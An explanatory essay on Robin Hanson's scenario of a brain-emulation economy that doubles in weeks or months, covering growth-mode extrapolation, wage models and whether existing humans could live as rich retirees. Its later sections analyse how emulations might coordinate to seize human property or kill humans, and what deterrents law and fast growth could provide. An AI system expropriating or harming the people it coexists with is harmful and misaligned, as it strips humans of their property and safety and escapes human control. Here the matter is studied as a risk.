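# What would happen to existing humans in an economy of brain emulations that doubles in weeks or months

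## Brain emulation, fast growth and the people already alive

A brain emulation is software that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has made one. If someone did, and it was cheap enough to run, firms could manufacture skilled labour much as they now manufacture machines, and the economy might double in weeks or months instead of the fifteen years or more it takes today. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has studied this scenario since the early 1990s. He expects incumbent humans, meaning the biological people alive when the transition begins, to end up as rich retirees. Others doubt that growth could be so fast, expect emulations to take what humans own, or point out that most people own too little to live on.

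### What an emulation is

Hanson called emulations "uploads" in his earlier work and "ems" in his later work. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) compares making one to porting a program. A programmer can move software to a new machine without understanding what it does, provided she understands the language it is written in. Engineers would likewise need good models of small brain units (synapses, cells or clusters of cells) and a record of how a particular brain connects them, but not a theory of how the whole brain thinks.

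*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a model that produces a brain's outputs through the same internal causes, and a simulation as a model that only matches the outputs. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary could write in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none. By this definition, the "digital twin" that Stanford University is planning would be a simulation. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, and imaging of that kind cannot pick out single neurons.

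In a 2008 IEEE Spectrum essay, *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson listed what an emulation requires: a scan that shows every part of every neuron, models of how each kind of part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and a computer able to run the result. The scan destroys the brain, because technicians chemically fix the tissue, slice it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the data for a whole human brain at 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes). Memory and the links between processors now limit large simulations more than processor speed does. Hanson guessed in 2008 that the cell models might take longest, and so far he looks right, since nobody can yet reliably infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure.

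By 2025 researchers had mapped the full wiring of adult fruit-fly brains, about 140,000 neurons each, but only about one cubic millimetre of human cortex, less than a millionth of the brain. In March 2026 the head of the startup Eon Systems claimed to have uploaded a whole animal in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026). The rebuttal *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* pointed out that the brain model only triggered walking, grooming and feeding routines already built into the simulated body. *The digital sphinx*, a preprint from the same year, made a similar point with an absurd example, a worm's brain controlling a fly's body.

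### Copies and speed

Two properties of emulations matter for the economics. The first is that anyone with the hardware and the file can copy one. A copy starts with all the memories and skills of the original, so nobody has to raise it or send it to school, and a firm can train one worker intensively and then run a million copies. In the IEEE Spectrum essay, Hanson roughly guessed that the first machine might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less.

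The other property is speed. Subjective time is time as a mind experiences it, and a faster computer gives an emulation more of it per calendar day. *The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016) takes 1,000 times human speed as typical. At that rate an emulation lives 1,000 subjective years in one calendar year and works an eight-hour shift in 29 seconds. The cost of running it rises roughly in proportion to speed, so an hour of its thought costs about the same at any speed, and Hanson does not count speed as a large cause of economic growth. He puts more weight on factories being able to produce workers as quickly as they produce other equipment, a mechanism he has also modelled formally. Speed matters more to the position of humans than to growth, because a fast emulation can think for years in the time a person takes to read a contract and consider it overnight.

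This scenario assumes that emulation arrives before anyone can write human-level software directly. Hanson made that assumption in 1994, while granting that many AI researchers disagreed with him about how hard such software would be to write. In *The Age of Em* he still put other AI at less than halfway to human ability when the first emulations appear. If even a faithful emulation of a fly needs years more laboratory work, programmers have those years and more to write human-level software first. The growth forecast in the 2008 essay would still apply if they did, since it requires only machines that do most important mental tasks as well as people do.

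### The series of growth modes

The forecast of weeks or months comes from very long-run economic history. A growth mode is a long period of roughly steady exponential growth, and its doubling time is how long total output takes to double. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, took estimates of world output by the economic historian Bradford De Long and extended them back to two million BC, which gave 54 data points. For most of that span, the figures are population estimates, which stand in for output on the assumption that people lived near subsistence. He then fitted three exponential curves, combining an old mode x and a new mode y with the formula (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). The larger a is, the more sudden the transition. In this fit, farming replaced foraging abruptly (a = 2.4), while industry has been replacing farming very gradually (a = 0.094).

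| Growth mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 (projected in 2000) | more than 9.2 |

The 6.3-year doubling time for industry is an inference, since world output has never doubled that fast. In Hanson's fit, the economy of 2000 was still partway through the slow change from farming to industry, so its doubling time, about 15 years, had not yet fallen to 6.3.

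To extrapolate, he assumes that the next jump in speed will resemble an earlier one. Farming grew about 246 times as fast as foraging, and industry, on the fitted figure, about 144 times as fast as farming. He also includes the jump from animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years, to foraging, which grew about 150 times as fast. Dividing 6.3 years by these ratios gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.3 and 2.1 weeks.

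The version in IEEE Spectrum is simpler and better known. It gives doubling times of about 250,000, 900 and 15 years, with jumps of 250-fold and 60-fold, and has the next economy doubling in "somewhere from a week to a month". However, dividing 15 years by 250 gives about three weeks, and dividing it by 60 gives three months. Starting from the 6.3 years of the earlier paper gives roughly a week to a month. Fifteen years may also be too short a starting figure. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth*, which also draws on De Long's estimates, has world output doubling in the 15 years to 1975 and taking 20 years or more since. Starting from 20 years, the same two jumps give one month and four months. The method can therefore produce anything from a week or so to a third of a year, and a doubling time of about a month is within that range but not obviously at its centre.

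Hanson counted nine doublings in the foraging era, seven in the farming era and ten so far in the industrial era. If a new growth mode had a similar number of doublings and each took a month, it would end within a year. In *The Age of Em*, he estimates a doubling time of under a month and a total duration of a year or two, and he has never claimed to see far beyond that.

Three jumps are a small sample, and Hanson tested the fit by repeating it with data only up to 1900. His preferred model then predicted that output would grow 22-fold over the twentieth century, but it grew 37-fold. The model put the arrival of the industrial mode at about 2060, forty years later than the estimate from the full data. Its estimate of that mode's doubling time hardly changed (6.4 years against 6.3), and he concluded that the method is better at estimating growth speeds than dates. His stated confidence varies.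 In the abstract of a later version of the paper, he writes that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time in days. The magazine essay opens with "I expect", but on his blog he called that wording a bit too bold and printed his last draft, which had "may". Critics question both the data and the physical possibility of such a jump. A commenter in the forum discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity* thought the data so bad that elaborate mathematics might add little to verbal debate.

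### What doubling every month means

A doubling time of "weeks or months" covers very different forecasts. An economy that doubles every month grows by a factor of 4,096 (2^12) in a year, while one that doubles every week grows by a factor of about 4.5 quadrillion (2^52).

If the economy doubles every month, output rises by about 2.3 per cent a day, so it grows as much in two days as an economy that doubles every 15 years grows in a year. Someone who goes away for a fortnight returns to an economy nearly 40 per cent larger. But for an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, a month lasts 83 subjective years, so the economy appears to grow more slowly than ours does to us, and only slower minds, such as those of humans, experience the upheaval.

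The run-up would be less abrupt. Hanson estimates that if the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, adjusted for the faster pace, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear break from trend, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that. People would have a few years of warning if they recognised that the transition had begun.

### Four things that could happen to humans

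Whether humans would "lose" in such an economy is really several questions, because the word covers four events with different causes.

Humans could lose their wages through competition alone. If an emulation does the same job for the price of its hardware and electricity, human pay falls below what a human needs to live. Hanson allows for exceptions, such as jobs serving and entertaining rich people who still want humans to do this work.

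Biological humans could also own a shrinking share of a growing stock of wealth. Their share falls whenever emulations and their backers accumulate wealth faster than humans do. In 1994 Hanson told readers who did not want to become much-copied uploads to get used to the idea of "leaving a rich but marginalized lineage".

Expropriation means taking property from its owners, by force or by law, without full compensation. It requires power and a decision to use it, and it could happen to a group whose share was rising as easily as to one whose share was falling. Finally, emulations could kill humans to get their property, in a war over something else, or by accident.

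A household could lose all its wages and most of its share of total wealth, yet become about a thousand times richer. Hanson wrote in 1994, "You could stop working, yet get richer and richer." Suppose a couple earn $80,000 a year and own $100,000 in a fund spread across the whole economy. At the start of January, emulations take over both their occupations, their pay stops permanently, and total wealth begins to double every month. The couple's fund grows by only 80 per cent a month, because part of the new wealth goes to the emulations and the firms that make them. The couple withdraw $5,000 at the end of each month to live on. By the end of December, they have about $108 million at constant prices. Total wealth has grown 4,096-fold and theirs about 1,085-fold, so their share is just over a quarter of what it was.

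The result depends heavily on how much the couple start with. If the fund held $5,000 instead of $100,000 and nothing else changed, they would have $4,000 after one month and $2,200 after two, and in the third month they could not cover their expenses. With anything less than $6,250 at the start, they would spend faster than the fund grew and eventually run out of money, even in an economy on its way to growing 4,096-fold. The example also assumes, optimistically, that returns take off in the same month that wages stop. If returns took off half a year later, the couple would first use up $30,000 of savings.

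The effect of expropriation on the richer couple would depend on when it happened and how much it took. A law that took 99 per cent of their fund at the end of December would leave them about $1.1 million, more than ten times what they started with. The same law in January would leave them $1,000. If it took everything, at any date, they would have no wage to fall back on, a position few expropriated owners have been in before.

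Money would give existing humans only limited protection against being killed. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects humans to live comfortably at the margins of the emulations' society, but adds that this society's instability would limit how long they could expect to live.

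## How copyable workers would speed growth and lower wages

Hanson's 1994 article uses the example of an emulated contract lawyer to explain how copying affects pay. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She is indifferent to having more people like herself around, and she would keep her job, spouse and possessions, so the copy would start with nothing. Hanson supposes that she agrees if she expects the copy to find its life worth living, which depends on whether a contract lawyer's pay covers some minimum standard of living. When pay is well above that minimum, the copy can even start in debt. An investor lends it the money for a computer to run on, and it repays the loan from its earnings.

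An emulated worker will keep agreeing to be copied until pay drops to the lowest wage she accepts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that contract lawyers earn $60 an hour and that an emulation's hardware, power and loan repayments cost $5 an hour. One emulated lawyer refuses to be copied for less than $40 an hour, and another accepts anything above $8. Both are copied until pay falls to $40. After that, only the second is copied, and pay falls to about $8. By then the world has far more contract lawyers than before, most of them copies of the second one, and everyone who wanted more than $8 has lost the work.

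The result would hold even if most emulations rejected this way of thinking. Hanson's argument requires only a few willing emulations in each trade, as long as there are too many to agree among themselves to keep pay up. Investors would seek them out, since a copy willing to work for little is likely to repay its loan. If no emulation has trained for a trade, copies could borrow to learn it, provided the pay covers their minimum and the cost of the training. Training costs can also keep pay up for a while. A family of copies might limit its numbers and charge well above its running costs to recover the cost of training its first member, at least until a rival family undercuts it.

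Few capable people today would work for bare subsistence, so if values stayed as they are, wages would stop falling well above that level. Hanson expects values to shift, because the emulations who accept the lowest pay get copied most. He expects the fastest-growing lineages to be those that earn the best long-run return on what they spend, so they would give up only the comforts that add nothing to their output, rather than become as poor as possible. He also lists things that would slow the process. Early emulations would lack good bodies, so janitors' jobs would be safe for longer than programmers'. People learn most jobs from co-workers, who would at first be human and slow. A million copies of one mind might also do badly in work where originality is valued.

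The story is incomplete because it follows one trade and holds the rest of the economy fixed. If the number of contract lawyers rises a thousandfold and nothing else changes, their pay will fall. But if emulations enter every trade at once, the number of firms that need contracts rises too.

### A model of the whole economy

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, fills that gap by adapting the standard growth model of economics textbooks. Total output Y depends on four things:

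Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

Here A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, from factories to education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input, so with α at 0.25, 1 per cent more labour gives about 0.25 per cent more output. Because the inputs multiply one another, more computers make each worker more productive, which is why, in the model, machines have so far raised wages.

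Hanson then splits labour into two parts, L = H + U, where H is human labour and U is the labour of machines that can replace humans, whether emulations or programs. Because the two are added together, another machine worker increases the labour supply just as another human would, whereas a loom still needs a weaver.

Wages then depend on whether investors build machine workers. Let P be the price of computer capital, which falls steadily, and let I be the interest rate. Someone who buys a computer must earn the interest on the money and make up for the fall in the computer's price, so the required return is P × (I + the rate at which P is falling) each year. As long as human workers earn less than that, nobody builds machine workers, so U stays at zero and wages rise with output per person. Eventually P falls far enough that a machine worker can earn the required return. Investors then build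 machine workers whenever the wage exceeds that return, and the extra labour pushes the wage back down to it.

From that point, wages follow the price of computers. If interest rates are steady and computer prices halve every two years, so do wages. Only a rapid rise in interest rates could interrupt the fall, because each machine would then have to bring in more income to repay the loan on it. This is the same process as with the contract lawyer's loan, but it happens in every trade at once.

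The growth rate follows from the same condition. Write g for the growth of output, a for the growth of technology, h for the growth of the human population and p for the rate at which computer prices fall. Before machine workers appear, steady growth is

g = (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

and afterwards it is

g = (a + (α + γ)p) / (1 − α − β − γ)

Hanson sets α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, and assumes that technology improves by 1 per cent a year and the human population grows by 1.5 per cent. He considers these values conservative. Computer prices that halve every two years fall at a continuous rate of about 35 per cent a year. The first equation gives a growth rate of 0.0207 / 0.48, or 4.3 per cent a year, which doubles output in 16 years. The second gives 0.1036 / 0.23, or 45 per cent a year, which doubles it in about 18 months.

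The tenfold jump occurs because the top of the fraction becomes five times as large and the bottom shrinks by about half. The top grows because the labour supply now expands as computers get cheaper, instead of through births. The bottom shrinks because the economy can now use its own output to make workers, who produce more output. After ten years of such growth, output would be about 90 times as large and the wage would be a thirty-second of its original level, so a job that had paid $40,000 a year would pay $1,250. There would be about 2,900 times as many workers, nearly all of them machines.

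### How far the model is from weeks or months

Hanson varies the assumptions, and the doubling time moves a good deal.

| Assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| No machine workers | 16 years |
| Machine workers can do every job | 18 months |
| The same, with α, β and γ each a fifth larger | under 6 months |
| The same as the 18-month case, but some jobs stay human | 27 months |
| Technology improves with experience; machines take under 4 per cent of labour's role | 13 months |

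In the 27-month case, customers insist on humans for some services, perhaps because being served by a real person carries status. The exponent on human labour falls from 0.25 to 0.05 instead of to zero, and human wages rise with output per person, by about 30 per cent a year. But the lower exponent also cuts the human wage to a fifth of what it would otherwise be at the same level of output, and growth at that pace would take between five and six years to make up the loss.

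Growth is fastest in the last case, where technology improves with accumulated production. A small amount of substitution then shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. With slightly more substitution (human labour's exponent at 0.24 instead of 0.241), the model has no steady growth rate and output accelerates without limit. Hanson sets this version aside to stay conservative.

None of the steady cases gives a doubling time of weeks. In the second growth equation, output would double every month only if the exponents added up to nearly 0.99 instead of 0.77, or if computer prices halved about every five weeks. If interest rates held steady, a year of monthly doubling would lower pay by 29 per cent with the higher exponents and by more than 99.9 per cent with the faster fall in computer prices.

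The forecast of weeks or months therefore rests mainly on Hanson's extrapolation from past growth modes. The growth model supports it only loosely, by showing that ordinary economic assumptions allow a large jump. In the growth paper, he cites the extrapolation for a median forecast that the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025, which is much slower than the weeks he published elsewhere. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey by Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised September 2025), found no sign yet that growth was rising.

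Two of Hanson's assumptions slow growth in the model. He usually keeps technological progress at a fixed pace however fast the economy grows, and he assumes returns diminish so strongly that doubling every input raises output by only about 70 per cent. Other assumptions speed growth up. Investors can produce and use any kind of capital instantly, and nothing wears out, which matters more the shorter the doubling time. Land is not a separate input in fixed supply, although the diminishing returns partly capture the limit it would impose. Hanson also assumes competitive wages, a steady interest rate, no new kinds of jobs, and a legal system in which those who finance machine workers get their money back.

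The simplest model assumes that machines become able to do every job at the same time. Hanson's second model instead has a continuous range of jobs, ordered by how large an advantage humans have over computers. Computers do the jobs at the bottom of the range, humans do those at the top, and the border between them moves up as computers get cheaper. Human wages equal what a computer earns multiplied by the human advantage in the border job, so they can rise for a long time as humans move into jobs where their advantage is larger.

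Machines could take over many jobs quickly. Hanson ranks jobs by how large an advantage humans have over machines, and supposes that this advantage is three times as large three-quarters of the way up the ranking as it is a quarter of the way up. If computer prices halved every two years and output per person grew by 22 per cent a year, machines could then go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three-quarters in four years. By the same equations, human wages would fall by a quarter over those four years while output per person more than doubled.

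### When pay falls across the economy

Later economists agree with Hanson that full automation would shrink the share of output paid as wages to almost nothing. They disagree about how high wages would be, since a tiny share of an enormous output can still provide a good living.

In a February 2025 forum post, *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, the economist Philip Trammell addresses the common question of why anyone would hire a human if a robot could do the same work for the price of a kilowatt-hour. He answers that a kilowatt-hour might be worth a great deal in such a world, because it could produce as much as a human can. Adding many workers to one trade lowers pay in that trade, as in the contract lawyer's case, but adding them to all trades, with equipment to match, resembles population growth, which does not necessarily make people poorer.

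Whether wages fall then depends on two properties of the economy. One is returns to scale, meaning what happens to output when every input doubles. The other is how closely machines substitute for humans. Perfect substitutes are interchangeable with humans. Near substitutes can run the economy alone, but a human working alongside them still adds something they lack. Holding other technology fixed, Trammell gets these results:

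| If all inputs double, output | Near substitutes | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| less than doubles | wages may rise or fall | wages fall |
| doubles | wages rise | wages may rise or fall |
| more than doubles | wages rise | wages rise |

Hanson's model belongs in the top right-hand cell, the only one where wages are sure to fall. Emulations also belong in the right-hand column, at least for desk work, since by definition they behave as the people they copy would. It is less clear which row they belong in. Trammell considers the middle row a reasonable description of today's economy, because natural resources, the main thing that investment cannot expand, earn only a small part of income, which Trammell and Korinek put below 5 per cent. The exponents in Hanson's model add up to 0.23 less than 1, a much tighter constraint that lowers his forecasts of both growth and wages.

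Wages can still fall in the middle row if machine workers get cheaper fast enough. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, capital can serve either as ordinary equipment or as robots, and doubling capital and labour doubles output. Wages grow at the rate of general technological progress minus α times the rate at which robots get cheaper relative to other equipment, where α is now the exponent on equipment. With Hanson's rates of 1 per cent for technology and 35 per cent for robots, and an α of one third, wages fall by about a tenth a year and halve every six and a half years. That is much slower than halving every two years because interest rates rise in this model, the exception Hanson allowed for. With the same α, wages would rise if robots got cheaper less than three times as fast as technology improved.

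Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a milder conclusion from a similar starting point. He studies artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do all the work people do, and finds that the wage settles at the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker. This is close to Hanson's arbitrage condition, but wages in Restrepo's model end up higher on average than before AGI. The results differ because the cost of replacing a worker eventually settles in Restrepo's model, while in Hanson's the cost of a machine worker halves every two years forever. Restrepo assumes that the computing power needed for each task eventually stops falling, and in his model the value of a unit of computing power settles too.

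Land worsens the outlook for workers. When Trammell and Korinek add land as a fixed input that earns 5 per cent of income, and technology improves only the machines, wages rise only if the elasticity of substitution between humans and machines is below 20. At an elasticity of 20, firms would cut the ratio of humans to machines by about 20 per cent if human pay rose 1 per cent relative to the cost of machines. No estimate exists for emulations, but in any job done at a screen they would surely be easier to swap for humans than an elasticity of 20 implies. In the model with land, faithful emulations would therefore lower wages unless other technology improved quickly enough to offset the effect.

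Wages could also fall because capital moves away from human workers. If a server hall full of emulations earns more than an office block, investors stop building offices, and the remaining human workers have less capital to work with. Trammell and Korinek model this with one sector that uses only machines and another that combines equipment with people. If a third of the second sector's income goes to equipment, technology in that sector must improve at least half as fast as in the machine-only sector to keep wages from falling.

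Wages may rise before they fall, and may later recover. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, simulate the combined effect of automation, which displaces workers, and investment, which gives the remaining workers more to work with. When machines take over all tasks within 20 years, wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete, and output goes on to grow by 18 per cent a year. When automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another scenario, which is close to a world of emulations without good bodies, machines quickly take over a large block of tasks and leave a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse but begin to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up with automation. The size of the wage drop in these simulations is nearly arbitrary. Trammell points out that another equally defensible way of extending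 today's data to full automation would give a different wage, and says he has confirmed this with Korinek.

### Pay below human subsistence

Hanson suggested in one sentence of his growth paper that wages might fall below what a human needs to live "if machine subsistence levels were lower". Matthew Barnett developed the argument at length in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. In a farming economy, hunger put a floor under wages. When pay dropped too low, people died, labour became scarce and pay recovered. If machines can do all the work, the labour supply does not shrink when humans go hungry, and the floor becomes the cost of running a machine. Barnett thinks that cost could fall well below the cost of feeding a person, because a machine that doesn't tire, slack or forget would produce more than a person from the same energy.

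Pay might fall that far in the short run, he suggests, because machine workers may multiply faster than the railways, factories and roads they need, leaving each extra worker little to work with. He does not rely heavily on this, since machine workers could also build railways and speed up research, and he thinks wages may well rise for years after AGI arrives. In the long run, he argues, technology runs into physical limits while land and energy stay scarce. Growth of just 1 per cent a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When progress stops, each additional worker lowers the pay of the rest. Land that could grow food would be worth more as a site for computers, and a person's wage might not buy a meal.

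Barnett guesses that human wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence by 2045 and a two in three chance by 2125. These guesses don't come from a model. Under Hanson's growth forecast, the long run might come much sooner. Growth by a factor of 10^129 takes about 430 doublings, or 36 years if the economy somehow kept doubling every month. Physical limits would then constrain growth within the lifetime of many people alive at the start, and Barnett's argument about the distant future would apply to them.

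One reply appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything. Barnett accepts the principle but denies that it would protect wages. It implies that humans could always find something useful to do, but sets no minimum on what they would earn. Restrepo's result is a stronger reply because a worker who saves expensive computing power earns a good wage, but it holds only while computing power stays expensive.

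Barnett commented on Trammell's post that Trammell's conditions for falling wages were almost exactly his own, although one reader took the post as a rebuttal. Trammell replied that he might be the more pessimistic of the two, because he gives weight to the possibility that capital will move away from human workers, which can lower wages even when returns to scale do not. They disagree mostly about how likely the conditions are, and neither has evidence that would settle the question.

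A better hope for human pay is that people will want some work done specifically by humans. Trammell and Korinek observe that Americans still spend a lot on horses a century after the car replaced them, and Korinek expects people to go on wanting human carers, athletes, artists and clergy. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can keep growing even when full automation is technically possible, if society reserves enough work for humans. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (October 2026) finds more generally that labour income can survive as the tasks that need humans dwindle, if technology or investment raises the value of the remaining human work fast enough.

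Customers' preference for human workers would protect human wages less against emulations than against other machines. A customer who wants a human nurse might accept an emulated one who remembers a childhood, has a sense of humour and worries about her patients. Customers who insist on a biological human would have to pay more, and emulations, who would make up most of the population, may not care whether a worker is biological. Human wages would then depend heavily on how much rich humans wanted to spend on hiring other humans.

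Barnett's estimates cover only wages. He is broadly optimistic about human welfare because he expects people to live on investments, state support and charity. However, he does not rule out that they could lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution.

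## Hanson's case that humans would become rich retirees

Hanson accepts that human wages would fall below what a human needs to live on, but he thinks humans could still do well because of what they own. When the first emulations start work, humans would hold nearly all the world's land, buildings, shares, patents and loans, and the new economy could grow only by renting, buying or borrowing from them. His account of the economics has changed little since 1994, but he has given more detailed reasons for expecting emulations to respect human property.

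### Living on capital

Humans would own nearly everything when emulations arrived, but in 1994 Hanson expected that most wealth until then would consist of people's ability to work. Emulations would destroy much of that ability's value. He argued that the value of everything else, including shares in firms that lend to emulations, would rise by more than enough to offset this loss, so someone whose holdings were close to the average would end up richer.

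Humans would receive money through the emulations' spending. Emulations would spend nearly all their pay on staying in operation, which in the IEEE Spectrum essay means renting a tiny body, a little space, power and a network connection. At first, humans would own the things that emulations rent. In the chapter summaries of *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects wages to make up a larger fraction of world income than they do now. That need not hurt humans, since most of those wages would pass to landlords, utilities and lenders.

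According to the 2008 essay, wages make up about two-thirds of all income in rich countries. Suppose all human wages vanished overnight and the remaining third, which comes from ownership, doubled every month along with the economy. By a rough calculation, humans as a group would regain their old income in about seven weeks. If the economy doubled every 18 months instead, as in the main case of Hanson's growth model, this would take nearly two and a half years. The easy retirement therefore depends a good deal on the forecast of very fast growth.

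After that point, human needs stay roughly fixed while human income keeps doubling, as with the couple and their $100,000 fund. In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, a talk at the Singularity Summit, Hanson (2012) said that even a small portfolio would soon support a comfortable life.

The economic premises so far are that returns on ordinary investments roughly keep up with growth, and that the price of feeding and housing a human rises more slowly than human wealth. Emulations must also repay their loans, which depends partly on law. Hanson suggested in 1994 that lenders could turn away any emulation whose copies had defaulted on purpose, or lend to a whole family of copies jointly, but noted that the law would have to allow such terms.

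Hanson's argument is also about humans in total. He writes that they could keep substantial wealth "as a group", and in *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, he describes them as rich "collectively". The mechanism does not give shares to people who have none, and Hanson has separate proposals for them involving taxes and insurance.

### Where the retirees would live

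In the same interview, Hanson expects emulations to gather in a few very dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, "at least for a while". They would crowd together to limit signal delay. A person reacts in about a tenth of a second, so an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed reacts in about a ten-thousandth of a second. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, enough for a round trip between points 15 kilometres apart. Two such emulations can therefore hold a natural conversation in virtual reality only if their hardware is within about 15 kilometres of each other. Rents near the centre would be so high that most humans could not live there.

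Life outside the cities would look familiar. Humans are too slow to change their own society much in a year or two, so Hanson argues in *The Age of Em* that most changes would come from outside human society, through wars, many new products, and shifts in wages, interest rates and land rents. He expects emulations to be grateful to humans but not to respect them.

How long "a while" lasts depends on how far the cities spread. If an emulation city started at 1,000 square kilometres, an invented figure, and its area doubled every month with the economy, it would cover all the land on Earth in a little over 17 months. Hanson's cities would spread more slowly because they also grow taller and denser, and the era might end first. But humans could lose their place on the land without anyone breaking a law. *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, lists being outbid by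 the rich among the fears that remain even if peace holds.

### Why emulations might leave human property alone

Whether emulations would honour humans' property deeds and share certificates is a political question, which Hanson answers by looking at how human groups treat one another. In 1994 he asked what would happen if our children took over and refused to repay their student loans or to pay for Social Security, the American state pension. He also asked what would happen if short people rose up tonight and killed all the tall people.

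Hanson granted that emulations could seize power and property if they coordinated, as could many other groups in most societies. He saw no clear military advantage for them beyond the speed and disruption of the change itself. An emulated soldier with a recent backup need not fear death, but Hanson treated this as another case of labour becoming cheaper, which does not determine whether attack or defence is easier.

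Such revolts are still rare, and Hanson thinks fear is part of the reason. Everyone belongs to some minority, so when a majority robs one group, its own members have reason to worry. If short people killed tall people tonight, they might attack blond people next week, and nobody knows where the killing would end. People also have ties to members of other groups. Short people have tall friends, and Hanson adds in the 2008 essay that left-handed and right-handed people trade with, befriend and marry one another so freely that a war between them is almost unthinkable.

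By 2012 Hanson was comparing humans to retirees. Workers could kill retirees and take their savings, but that would threaten the institutions everyone else relies on. *The Age of Em* applies this argument to emulations. If they use the same courts, banks and governments as humans, or closely connected ones, they cannot cancel humans' claims without casting doubt on their own. Direct social ties to humans would give them another reason not to.

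Hanson admits that the comparison is imperfect, because workers expect to grow old and emulations do not expect to become human. But he argues that emulations would expect to retire. Experience makes minds inflexible, so within a few subjective centuries an emulation would lose its work to younger ones and move to slow, cheap hardware. It would then depend on others to respect its property, much as a human would. At the typical speed, a subjective century takes about five weeks, so most emulations would expect to retire within a few months.

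Hanson's case does not require emulations to share human values. In Overcoming Bias' *Prefer Law to Values*, he compares choosing future robots to choosing a country to retire in. A sensible retiree would care more about low prices, familiar company and protection from thieves than about how the inhabitants answer a values survey. He thinks humans could prosper for a long time among far more capable robots if the robots used the same law to keep peace with humans as among themselves. In Overcoming Bias' *Chalmers Reply #2*, he similarly argues that it would be easier and safer to enforce contracts in which older generations pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties than to try to prove that an AI's values will always stay benign.

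*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Hanson has several times called law humanity's best protection without explaining much. The post starts from a rule: the powerful will take property if its value, minus the cost of stealing it, is greater than what the owner might produce with it. Retired humans add no useful labour, so they are safe only if stealing from them is expensive.

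Fast growth might deter emulations from seizing humans' wealth. Suppose humans own 5 per cent of all wealth and emulations own the rest. Seizing everything would make emulations 5.3 per cent richer, but an economy that doubles every month grows that much in a little over two days. If the seizure disrupted courts and banks enough to halt growth for three days, emulations as a group would lose more than they gained. If humans still owned 90 per cent, however, a seizure would multiply the emulations' wealth tenfold, which is worth more than three months of growth. On these figures, which are not Hanson's, the temptation is greatest at the start, when emulations are few and remember being human most vividly. The calculation also treats emulations as a single group, and a small faction that kept the seized wealth for itself might gain far more than it lost.

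Such a faction might be easier to assemble among emulations than among short people. Hanson expects most wages to go to about 1,000 clans, each made up of all the copies of one person, and he expects clan members to trust one another more than relatives do today. A thousand clans could agree on a seizure far more easily than billions of strangers. But clans might also have more reason to fear becoming the next victims, because Hanson thinks shifting coalitions of clans could dominate the politics of emulation cities, and a clan could lose its place in the winning coalition within a month.

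### What would make revolt likelier

Groups do fight when they live apart. Hanson's examples in 1994 were neighbouring nations, ethnic minorities under governments run by others, and slaves and other sharply segregated classes. He concluded that the best way to keep the peace was to let emulations live and work among ordinary people, and lend and sell to one another through the institutions humans use. He warned against banishing them to space, the seas or the attic to spare other people's feelings, and thought it especially unwise to tax them very heavily or treat them as property. He also opposed delaying emulation, partly because supporting technologies would keep improving in the meantime, making the eventual change more sudden and increasing the risk of military and social upheaval.

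Hanson's warning about slavery matters more to his argument than his later work might suggest. In both the 2008 essay and the 2012 talk, he said that most of his forecasts hold whether emulations are slaves, debtors or free. That may be true of wages and growth, but peace would depend on whether emulations are enslaved if slaves are among the groups most likely to rebel. Owners would gain little by taking that risk, since Hanson points out in *The Age of Em* that low emulation wages would remove most of the profit from owning slaves.

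His picture of where everyone lives is also hard to reconcile with his advice. Emulations would fill a few cities, humans would live far away, and most emulations would think a thousand times faster than humans. The two groups seem more like two nations than like short and tall people. Shared banks and courts could survive the distance, and Hanson expects some emulations to run at human speed to deal with humans. But friendship and marriage, on which the comparison with short people largely depends, would be much harder to maintain.

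### Are rich owners "sidelined"?

Hanson describes this future in gloomy terms, calling humans "marginalized" and writing of robots "sidelining ordinary humans". Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist at George Mason University, objected in a review on Econlib that these words don't fit the scenario. If foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90 per cent of the industrial world's assets, he argued, nobody would call them marginalized, even if none of them ever sat on a company board. In a follow-up on the same site, he asked whether anyone should feel sorry for General Motors' majority shareholders because they do not assemble cars.

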